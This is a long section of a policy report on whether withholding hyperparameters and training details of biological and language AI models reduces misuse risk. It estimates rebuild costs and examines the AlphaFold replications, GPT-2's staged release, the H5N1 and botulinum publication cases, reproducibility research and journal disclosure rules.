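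A standard estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Computing the gradients during training takes about twice as many operations.

Suppose a developer trains a model of 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens and withholds the settings. The full run takes

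6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations

A rebuilder could look for good settings with 100 trial runs, each with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens. Together these take

100 × 6 × 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about 0.3% of the full run. If the full run cost $100,000, the search would cost less than $300. A careful rebuilder might also check that the settings still work on larger models. Ten runs with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens would add another 2.9% of the full run.

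A hyperparameter search can cost as much as the final pretraining run, as IBM's did for Granite 3 8B. A company like IBM is competing for the best possible result, so it has reason to keep searching long after the settings are good enough. If a rebuilder did need a search on that scale, withholding the settings would roughly double the bill for computing power. That might stop a group that can afford only one run, but it would only delay a richer group.

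### Settings that fail only at full scale

All of this assumes that a bad setting reveals itself in a small run. Some don't, because the fault appears only when the model is very wide or the training very long, and each retry may then cost a large part of a full run. If three attempts at the model in the example each failed halfway, they would use

3 × ½ × (4.2 × 10²²) = 6.3 × 10²² operations

That is one and a half times the cost of a successful run and more than 500 times the cost of the 100 small trials. Withholding a record of settings that had already worked for a full run would therefore be a real obstacle to this rebuilder.

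But three such failures in a row would be unlucky. Engineers watch the loss during training and can stop when it starts to climb. They also save checkpoints, so they can return to one from before the climb and continue with a lower learning rate.

The risk also depends on what other developers have published. DeepSeek-V3's settings are a tested starting point for a large language model of a standard design. A new architecture, or a model trained on DNA, may have no comparable example. Step Law and most of the µP experiments concern transformers trained on text, so their results may not carry over to other designs and data.

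### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

The best evidence from biology comes from independent teams that rebuilt Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2021 DeepMind published a detailed description of the model along with its weights and inference code, but withheld the training code and the prepared training data.

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) wrote their own training code and retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch. The run took about 50,000 processor-hours on 44 graphics processors (GPUs), or 47 days if all of them ran continuously. It was still going during much of CASP15, the 2022 round of a protein structure prediction competition, about a year after DeepMind published AlphaFold 2. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the rebuilt training data, compares the two models on 90 protein structures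 from that competition. OpenFold scored 73.8 on average and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

DeepMind had published the hyperparameters, and Ahdritz and colleagues used the same values for the model, the data and the loss. DeepMind's description was ambiguous in only a few places. For example, one step filtered a public database for suitable groups of related proteins. DeepMind got 355,993 groups, but Ahdritz and colleagues got only 270,262 from the same database. Training a separate model to predict structures for these proteins would have cost too much, so they used AlphaFold 2's published weights and added the predicted structures to the training data.

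Even with nearly all the details, some runs went wrong. The accuracy score normally rose to about 0.83 (out of 1) within a few thousand steps, but in these runs it got stuck between 0.30 and 0.35. The cause was a limit on the size of the main training error. AlphaFold 2's procedure applied the limit to every protein in 90% of batches, so early in training many batches contained little that the model could learn from. Ahdritz and colleagues instead applied it to about 90% of the proteins within each batch. All 15 runs with this change converged quickly, whereas under the old procedure one run in five had failed and two had converged late. They could not tell whether the fault lay in AlphaFold 2's method or in their own code.

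No formula for learning rates would have predicted this problem. A structure-prediction model has many settings with no counterpart in a language model, such as how long a piece of each protein to train on or how heavily to penalize overlapping atoms. If DeepMind had withheld these settings, rebuilding the model would have been harder than the language-model example suggests. However, OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training time, so a team searching for the settings could abandon a run that wasn't improving this quickly without losing much training time.

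### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 extends the method to proteins combined with other molecules, including DNA and drugs. DeepMind published it in May 2024 without code or weights, and outsiders could use it only through a website that allowed ten predictions a day, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). DeepMind later released the code for non-commercial use and offers the weights to academic scientists on request, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. But the paper included from the start a long supplement explaining the algorithms and how DeepMind had trained the model.

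The supplement was enough for others to start work. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from it and then changed parts of the design. Their first version appeared in November 2024, six months after AlphaFold 3. According to Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, three graduate students at MIT built it in four months. Boltz-1 used about a quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing time, training for 68,000 steps with a batch size of 128, compared with nearly 150,000 steps and a batch size of 256. Wohlwend and colleagues report accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's and credit some of the saving to their own improvements. An earlier rebuild, OpenFold, also helped them by supplying about 270,000 of their training structures.

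Others reached similar results independently. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after AlphaFold 3. ByteDance's Protenix fully reproduces AlphaFold 3, and its developers report leading results on several kinds of molecular interaction.

Copying AlphaFold 3 exactly has taken longer. The OpenFold team set out to reproduce the model bit for bit. OpenFold (2025) released a preview of OpenFold3 but still listed full parity as a future goal. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released the training data and updated weights and code. It described the model as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most tasks but said that predicting how antibodies bind to their targets still needed improvement.

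AlphaFold 3 has kept a lead on that task. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a 2026 review, cites a test in which it succeeded for 47.9% of antibody pairs, significantly more than the other models. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, also from 2026, reports that Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, is slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3*, which introduced another open model, claims only to have narrowed the gap. More computing power or better data preparation could explain AlphaFold 3's lead, and nobody has isolated the effect of any particular setting.

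These projects show that a small, capable team can rebuild a leading biological model within months when its developers have withheld code and weights. They are weaker evidence about withholding hyperparameters, because DeepMind had described its training procedure in both cases. A team without that description would have needed longer, but the AlphaFold cases can't show how much longer. The replication of GPT-2, which the next section covers, comes closer to testing how much difficulty missing hyperparameters add.

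### Hyperparameters compared with other obstacles

Only people who train a new model have to replace all the withheld settings. People who run or fine-tune released weights can do without the original settings, and those who fine-tune can find their own by trial and error with little compute. Fine-tuning the model from the earlier example on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so 100 attempts would use about 0.1% as much compute as the original training run.

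| Obstacle | Running released weights | Fine-tuning them | Training a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | Needed to make anything the model designs | The same | The same |
| Data | None needed | A small, chosen set | The full training set |
| Skill | Basic programming | Some experience of training models | A capable team |
| Computing power | Little | Modest | A full training run, and often several |
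| Missing hyperparameters | No effect | A few cheap trials | A search that costs from under 1% of the run to as much as the run itself |

For biological models, the table lists the obstacles roughly from largest to smallest. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured all five on the same model, and the rank of data depends on whether the data are public. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures it learned from, took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. Nobody could afford to repeat that work to copy a model, but the archive is free to download. If the necessary data were secret or did not yet exist, obtaining them would be a far greater obstacle than any missing hyperparameter.

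A rebuilder may also need less data than the original developer used. Ahdritz and colleagues trained OpenFold on 10,000 protein chains, about 7.6% of the full set, and its accuracy score still passed 0.81, compared with a peak of 0.83 with all the data. Variety mattered more than quantity, since about 6,400 chains covering only a tenth of the known types of fold gave worse results than 5,000 chains chosen at random. Righetti and colleagues think that data may be a strong bottleneck for harmful uses of biological models, but they stress that this is uncertain and probably differs between problems.

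The skill required is harder to estimate. Three students were enough to build Boltz-1, but they were trained researchers at a leading university, and few people could have done the same. A team that can write and debug the training code for such a model can almost certainly run a hyperparameter search too. Coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) may lower the skill needed for both.

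Laboratory work comes first because a biological model produces only predictions and sequences on a computer. Someone who wants to cause harm with a sequence still has to obtain the DNA and turn it into something that works, whether or not the developer published a learning rate. Righetti and colleagues therefore recommend controls at this stage, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders. They consider these controls harder to get around with coding agents than software safeguards.

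## Withholding until risks are judged to be reduced

A developer who promises to publish training details "once the risks are mitigated" might be waiting for better screening of DNA orders or a new safeguard in the model, or might have no specific condition in mind. Outsiders can hold the developer to the promise only if they can tell when the risks count as mitigated.

### The four parts of a release condition

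A usable condition specifies:

1. the risk, meaning who might do what with the withheld item that they couldn't do without it;
2. the measure that would reduce the risk, such as a medicine, a safeguard or a reassuring test result;
3. the judge, who decides whether the measure works;
4. the trigger, which is the event or date that obliges the developer to publish or to reconsider.

Suppose a company withholds the learning-rate schedule of a genome language model because the schedule would help someone retrain the model with dangerous viruses added to the data. The company could promise to publish the schedule once a named outside laboratory has retrained the model in this way and found it no more useful for designing viruses than existing public tools. It could also promise to review the decision after 12 months, whatever the laboratory finds. If the company says only that it will withhold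 the schedule "until the risks are mitigated", it has not specified a judge, a test, a threshold or a review date, so nobody could show that it had broken its promise.

### Delay, staged release, redaction and coordinated disclosure

Developers and scientists withhold work in several ways that are easy to confuse. In a simple delay, they publish nothing until they are ready to publish everything. In permanent redaction, they publish the work without the hazardous part and do not plan to restore it. If they promise to restore that part "later" but do not specify what would trigger its release, the redaction can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

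In a staged release, the developer releases something useful at each stage. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that there is no standard interval between stages, and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The developer also has to secure whatever it has not yet released. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

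Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details once users can install it. The researcher usually sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publishes even without a patch, which keeps the vendor from stalling. This practice has all four parts of a release condition. The flaw is the risk, the patch is the measure, anyone can test whether the patch works, and the patch or the deadline triggers publication.

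OpenAI borrowed a term from computer security in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describing its decision to withhold the full version of the language model GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". But there was no equivalent of a software patch to protect the public from convincing fake text, and OpenAI set no deadline for releasing the model.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI released the smallest version, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the dataset and the training code. The paper gave the number of layers, their width and the batch size, but not the learning rate or the number of training steps.

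OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce fake social media posts, spam or phishing messages. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but expected its decision to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for debate. It didn't say what would have to happen before it released the rest, and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly in six months.

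| 2019 | Largest version released | Released or shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of output from all four sizes; larger versions for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

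(OpenAI at first counted the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with four universities and institutes. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that in a study by partners at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute later showed that fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 could write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Other partners studied bias and the detection of machine-written text.

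Detection was the closest thing to a defence, but it wasn't accurate enough. In August OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to work. The one it released in November caught about 95% of the largest model's output. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 1,000 are machine-written, with a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It would catch 950 of the machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,950 posts by people. At 99.9%, it would catch 999 and wrongly flag 999.

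OpenAI released the full model anyway. It said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and that readers found the largest version only slightly more credible than the one before it (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. These reasons were sensible, but someone who gave more weight to the propaganda and the poor detectors could have argued for waiting, and nothing OpenAI had said in February would have settled the argument.

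By then two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already rebuilt the largest version and published its weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report that the pair had no previous experience of language modelling and that the training run used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students took their code and hyperparameters from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and made no substantial changes to the hyperparameters. Grover's developers were also withholding its largest versions at first, but their code and hyperparameters still helped the students rebuild a different withheld model.

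Recreating the data took more work. Gokaslan and Cohen collected web pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had, and removed duplicates, very short pages and text that wasn't in English. They couldn't tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and they couldn't reach GPT-2's developers for details. Their model still predicted text about as well as the original on most test sets. The missing hyperparameters were hardly an obstacle, because GPT-2 had a standard design and a similar model had been published. They would have been more of an obstacle to making an exact copy, but someone who wanted to misuse the model wouldn't have needed one.

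The students argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, and that it wasn't hard. They also argued that models of this kind were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

Nobody had documented serious misuse of GPT-2 by the time of its full release, which suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger of the model itself. The delay may have helped, but the model may also have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, and the evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. Willison (2024) noted that by May 2024 anyone could train the smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the gradual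 release as practice for more dangerous systems, since the field had no examples of its own to learn from.

The staged release covered the weights but not the training recipe. In Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), Gokaslan says that OpenAI never released the dataset or any of the training code. He and Cohen created a substitute, OpenWebText, which for a time in 2023 was the most downloaded of some 20,000 open datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In February 2019, OpenAI had given a safety reason for withholding the dataset and code. It is hard to see what safety reason remained after November, when anyone could download the finished model.

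### The H5N1 influenza papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals in the laboratory. The natural virus rarely passes from person to person but is often fatal. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites 454 deaths among 860 confirmed human cases since 2003. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had reached a similar result with a different experiment, submitted his to *Nature*.

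The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers and recommended publishing them only in redacted form. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that the board wanted the authors to remove details that would let people "who would seek to do harm" repeat the experiments. The board did not want to withhold those details from anyone with a legitimate need for them. Health officials who monitor bird flu, for example, would want to know which mutations to look for.

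This plan required a system for deciding who, in many countries, had a legitimate need for the details, and for keeping the details secure after they were shared. No such system existed, and US policy left little room for one. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research had to be either open or classified. Classifying the papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Export controls were the only other legal route, and the Dutch government tried to apply them to Fouchier's work.

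In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to pause experiments of this kind. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured eventually publishing the work in full, partly because a system for restricted sharing would be hard to set up quickly. The US board reviewed revised manuscripts in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

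The board reversed its decision because it judged the papers differently on a second reading, not because of a new vaccine or sharing system. A third of the voters still disagreed about one of the papers. The US government introduced policies for vetting such research before funding it, but *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* describes the underlying disputes as unresolved two years later, with journal editors left to decide whether to publish and usually doing so. Microsoft researchers later tried a middle option between open publication and secrecy by offering tiered access to a study of protein design.

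### The botulinum toxin reported as type H

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at a California public health laboratory reported an eighth type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. The team had found the bacterium that produces it in a patient with botulism and reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralize the toxin. The team published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but, with the journal's agreement, left out the toxin's genetic sequence. The journal gave the lack of an antitoxin as the reason. Branswell, a health journalist, reported that the journal planned to add the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin.

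The journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, said he knew of no earlier case of life scientists voluntarily withholding findings for security reasons, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. Fouchier, who had been involved in similar disputes, thought the team could have waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything. Hooper replied that the discovery was important enough to announce promptly.

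The team had also withheld the bacterial strain. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for it in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014, according to KNKX (2014). A scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute said that earlier access would have given them "a jump on things". GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) adds that Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Germany, had repeatedly asked for the sequence.

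*Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (GBH, 2014) reports that by December 2014, less than a year after the CDC received the strain, tests had shown that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked. The CDC and researchers at the University of Wisconsin found that the toxin was a hybrid with parts resembling types A and F, and that type A antitoxin neutralized it. According to CIDRAP News, this finding made the sequence less risky to release, and the US Food and Drug Administration consulted the CDC before publishing its own report, after which the sequence became public.

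### What made one condition checkable

| | Risk | Measure | Judge | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing | Not specified beyond further research | OpenAI | A public discussion after six months |
| H5N1 papers | Someone repeats the experiments to do harm | Sharing the methods only with vetted readers | A US advisory board, then the journals | None |
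| Botulinum toxin | Someone uses a toxin that has no antidote | An antitoxin | The journal | Development of the antitoxin |

The botulinum condition could be checked by experiment. A laboratory can give animals the toxin with and without the antitoxin and count the survivors, and another laboratory can repeat the test. GPT-2's risks depended on what large numbers of people might do with fake text, and no experiment could show that they wouldn't misuse it.

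A more precise condition would not necessarily have been better. If OpenAI had promised to release GPT-2 once a detector reached 99.9% accuracy, the condition would have been easy to check, but it might have kept the model secret for years over misuse that hardly appeared.

The botulinum condition had a similar flaw. The journal was waiting for a new antitoxin, but the finding that an existing one worked removed the worry. The plan also didn't specify how good a new antitoxin had to be. Arnon's team had already made one in rabbits that protected mice from the strain, though CIDRAP News reported that its potency was fairly low. Requiring that doctors have an effective antitoxin, old or new, would have been better.

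The case also shows that whoever judges the risks needs access to what is withheld. The condition could have been checked from the start, but the CDC could not check it without the strain. If Arnon's team had supplied the strain in 2011, tests might have shown before publication that there was no reason to withhold anything. The same problem would arise with an AI training recipe, because an outside laboratory can't easily find out what somebody could build with the recipe unless the developer lets it use the recipe.

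If the developer of a biological AI model is worried about a specific ability, such as designing a working protein of a certain kind, the situation is closer to the botulinum case than to the GPT-2 case, because a laboratory can test for that ability. If the developer is worried about misuse in general, it is closer to the GPT-2 case.

### Permanent secrecy, rivals and wasted time

Critics can object that withholding something until a condition is met amounts to permanent secrecy if nobody can verify the condition. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-2's training code for a stated reason and kept withholding it after that reason had lapsed. This is more likely when a company benefits commercially from secrecy, because it then has no incentive to notice that a risk has passed.

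Defenders can reply that this is an argument for better conditions, with a review date and an independent judge. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors can report unflattering findings without fear of losing access. Such a board could also keep a copy of the withheld settings so that they aren't lost when engineers leave. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies agree on criteria for delaying or redacting methods.

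A fixed publication deadline, like those used in computer security, would be harder to defend. Publishing an unpatched flaw warns users, who can switch the program off, but the public can't protect itself this way from a dangerous training recipe. When the review date arrives, the judge should therefore have to publish a new decision with reasons, and the details should stay secret only if those reasons are convincing. This would answer the objection, but it depends on independent judges, and most AI developers still make these decisions themselves.

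Another objection is that withholding is futile if a rival publishes first. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI replied that even a short delay can be worthwhile. Some evidence supports this. Hugging Face and Grover's developers also held back their larger models, and as of its August update OpenAI knew of no public release of a model as large as the full GPT-2, so the restraint lasted about six months. OpenAI also found coordination awkward because it had to discuss unreleased systems with competitors and often didn't know whom to contact.

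A developer can account for rivals by treating the publication of an equivalent model or recipe as one of its triggers for releasing what it withheld. For hyperparameters, this trigger may already have been met if another developer has published settings that work for a similar model.

The most damaging objection is that a delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time to build defences. In the botulinum case, Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding restricted the number of groups able to develop a countermeasure, even though the information was withheld because no countermeasure existed. OpenAI did better with GPT-2, because it gave partners the unreleased versions and published samples for training detectors, though nine months wasn't enough to produce a reliable detector.

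A developer that withholds information until defences are ready should give the people working on those defences what they need from the first day, while keeping it from everyone else. This is fairly easy if the developer withholds only hyperparameters, since few defenders need them. But the developer also has to say which defence it is waiting for. If it can't build that defence itself, as with screening by every company that makes DNA, the wait could last indefinitely, so the developer should commit to a date for deciding whether withholding the hyperparameters still makes any difference.

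## What other scientists lose

When a developer withholds training details, how much other scientists lose depends on what they want to do. They can confirm a model's test score with just the weights or access to a running copy. But if they doubt the developer's explanation for that score, they may have to train the model again, which requires knowing the settings.

### Three ways to check a result

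Scientists repeat a computation by rerunning the original training and tests with the same data, code and settings. If the results match, apart from small rounding differences, this shows that the published account is complete and that the original result wasn't a one-time error.

Other scientists can also repeat the study with new data, often using code they wrote themselves. If the finding holds, it probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one dataset or program.

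The easiest way to check a paper's results is to give the released model questions with known answers and compare its score with the one in the paper. A scientist can do this without training a model.

| Check | Weights | Code | Data | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the computation | Useful for comparison | Training and test code | The original training and test data | All of them |
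| Repeating the study with new data | Not needed | The original, or new code written from a full description | New data | The originals for a close comparison, otherwise a new search |
| Using the released model | Needed, unless the developer offers access to a running copy | Code to run the model | Test data only | None from training |

Suppose a developer releases the weights of a protein model and claims that the model scores 80% on a standard test, that an older model scores only 74%, that the improvement comes from a new kind of layer, and that leaving viral proteins out of the training data did not harm the model's other abilities.

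Anyone with the weights can check the 80%. To check the claim about the new layer, a scientist has to train a second model without it and keep everything else the same. The older model's 74% is a fair comparison only if the developer put as much effort into finding good settings for it as for the new model. Checking the last claim requires another training run with the viral proteins included. The weights can show that the model does badly on viral proteins, but not whether the cause is the missing data or something else, such as a short training run.

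A scientist without the original hyperparameters can still search for new settings and find out whether a method works at all. But if the new result disagrees with the published one, the scientist can't tell whether the claim was wrong or the different settings caused the disagreement.

### How much settings change conclusions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), by Peter Henderson and colleagues, gave an early warning that chance and details of the setup can change results in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers tested four widely used algorithms on simulated robots. They ran one algorithm ten times with identical hyperparameters, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. A statistical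 test gave p = 0.0016, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence that one method was better, even though both groups had used the same method. Changing the size of the network or switching to another public implementation of the same algorithm could also alter the results considerably.

Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) studied the problem more systematically in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They took five tasks, ranging from image recognition to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule, and varied one source of chance at a time. The choice of examples for training and testing affected the scores most. Repeating the search for hyperparameters changed them about as much as starting from different random weights. Ideally, researchers would run a new search every time they repeat an experiment, but few have the computing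 power. They found that a single search, followed by runs that vary as many other sources of chance as possible, came closer to this ideal than the usual shortcuts and took 51 times less computing power than running a new search each time.

Both studies are several years old and used models that are small by today's standards, but the problem persists in language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared ten optimizers, the procedures that turn slopes into weight updates. Developers of new optimizers had claimed that theirs trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen and colleagues carefully tuned every optimizer, including AdamW, on models of 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and 1.1 times as fast on the largest.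 Many of the earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. Correcting the learning rate in one commonly copied AdamW recipe doubled training speed on a small model.

A short calculation shows how uneven tuning can produce an improvement from nothing. Suppose two methods are equally good, and that scores under different reasonable settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A researcher tries 20 settings for the new method and reports the best, but tries only one for the old method. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method can be expected to lead by

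0.5 × 1.87 = 0.93 points

To tell whether a researcher tuned one method more than another, readers need to know how many settings the researcher tried for each, not just which settings worked best. Developers disclose that number less often than the settings themselves.

Fair comparisons are difficult even for researchers who explain what they did. *HELICS* (Abdel-Azim and Lin, 2026) presents a model that generates artificial human genetic data. Abdel-Azim and Lin trained it on about 418,000 people and compared it with older generators. Many of these can't use so large a dataset, so they ran them under their stated settings. One older program, Sim1000G, matched the frequencies of rarer variants better than HELICS on the chromosome they examined most closely. Because they describe the set-up, readers can judge how much of HELICS's advantage elsewhere comes from its design rather than its larger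 dataset.

### The rules authors face

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to every paper. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Guo and Henao, 2026) includes the checklist's questions and guidelines along with the answers. Authors have to state whether they specify the training and test details "necessary to understand the results", including hyperparameters and how they chose them. They can put the full details in an appendix or the code. Another question covers computing power, and under the guidelines authors should disclose whether the whole project used more than the reported experiments did, for example in failed runs. An honest answer gives readers some idea of how much tuning took place.

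The rules on code are looser. Reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. In 2022 NeurIPS explicitly accepted "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer. A paper that introduces a new model must still offer some way to reproduce or verify its results, but access to a hosted model can be enough, even if it's limited to registered users.

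The checklist also has a question on safeguards. Authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should control its use, for example through usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. Guo and Henao answered that the question did not apply because their model represents cells and doesn't design biological sequences.

Most papers can meet both demands, because the safeguards apply to the released model and not to the text of the paper. An author could restrict access to the weights and still report the learning rate. The demands conflict only if the training details are themselves hazardous, and the guidelines don't explain what to do then. The author can answer "No" to the question about training details and give a reason, which NeurIPS accepts in principle, but the reviewers have to decide whether the reason is good enough.

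Journals give their editors more discretion over what authors must share. According to Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, *Nature* requires authors to make data, code and protocols "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". *Nature*'s editors can still accept restrictions. Since 2011, *Science* has also applied its data rules to the computer code used to create or analyse data, but its editors can agree to exceptions. In 2023 it published a paper on AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model that predicts which mutations cause disease. DeepMind released the code but withheld the trained weights to prevent unsafe uses.

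### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

*Nature* made its best-known exception for AlphaFold 3, a model from DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues' *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* described the model on 8 May 2024. The companies withheld the working code and the weights, but not the hyperparameters. In place of code, the supplement contained pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a computer can't run.

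| Item | May 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the design and training | Published | Published |
| Code to run the model | Withheld | Published for non-commercial use |
| Weights | Withheld, with a web server for non-commercial use | Available to academics on request |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld |

Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code, but did not get it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version before publishing it.

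Dunbrack, Wankowicz, Beltrao and seven other scientists protested in a letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They objected that the server allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although one of the AlphaFold3 paper's central claims was that the model could predict how such molecules bind. They expected turning the pseudocode into working code to take months. They considered the amount of disclosure "appropriate for an announcement on a company website" but not for a scientific paper. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised on X to release the model, with its weights, for academic use within six months. The letter had over 1,000 signatures by the end of May.

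Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal accepts that authors can't always share code openly. She said its editors weigh many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", and can ask for substitutes such as pseudocode. *Nature* made a different argument in an editorial on 22 May. It wanted to work with private companies because they fund most of the world's research and don't publish much of it in peer-reviewed journals.

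Critics replied that *Nature* had one standard for companies and another for academics. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, whose group had rebuilt AlphaFold 2, worried that the exception would lower standards across the field. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford wrote that companies don't have to share their products, but called what *Nature* had published "an advertisement and at best a white paper". Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who had signed the letter, suggested in *Undark* that DeepMind should have posted a preprint until it was ready to release everything.

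The editorial's argument has some merit, because a company blog post would probably have contained far less than the paper's supplement, which several teams used to rebuild the model within months. But the argument doesn't justify refusing to show a reviewer the code in confidence. Reviewers routinely handle unpublished work, and letting Dunbrack run the model would have done DeepMind little harm.

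DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024, within the promised six months. *Nature* then attached a notice to the paper, Abramson, Adler and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024), which links to the code. Scientists still have to ask DeepMind for the weights, and it grants access at its "sole discretion".

Commercial interests seem to have been the main reason for the restrictions. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific research, told *Nature* that the company wanted to make the model accessible while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The restrictions are consistent with that aim, since a server that rejects new drug-like molecules is of little use to a rival drug company, and the terms for both the code and the weights prohibit commercial use.

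Biosecurity came up mainly in Skipper's defence. Johnson noted that DeepMind had never explicitly cited it as a reason for limiting access. DeepMind's own safety assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), was published on the day of the launch and concluded, after consultation with more than 50 experts, that the model could be released safely. Griffin and colleagues found no material increase in risk over structure-prediction tools already available, and stressed that AlphaFold can't design new proteins. The server blocked a few viral protein sequences, but they presented this as a trial of screening methods for more powerful future models.

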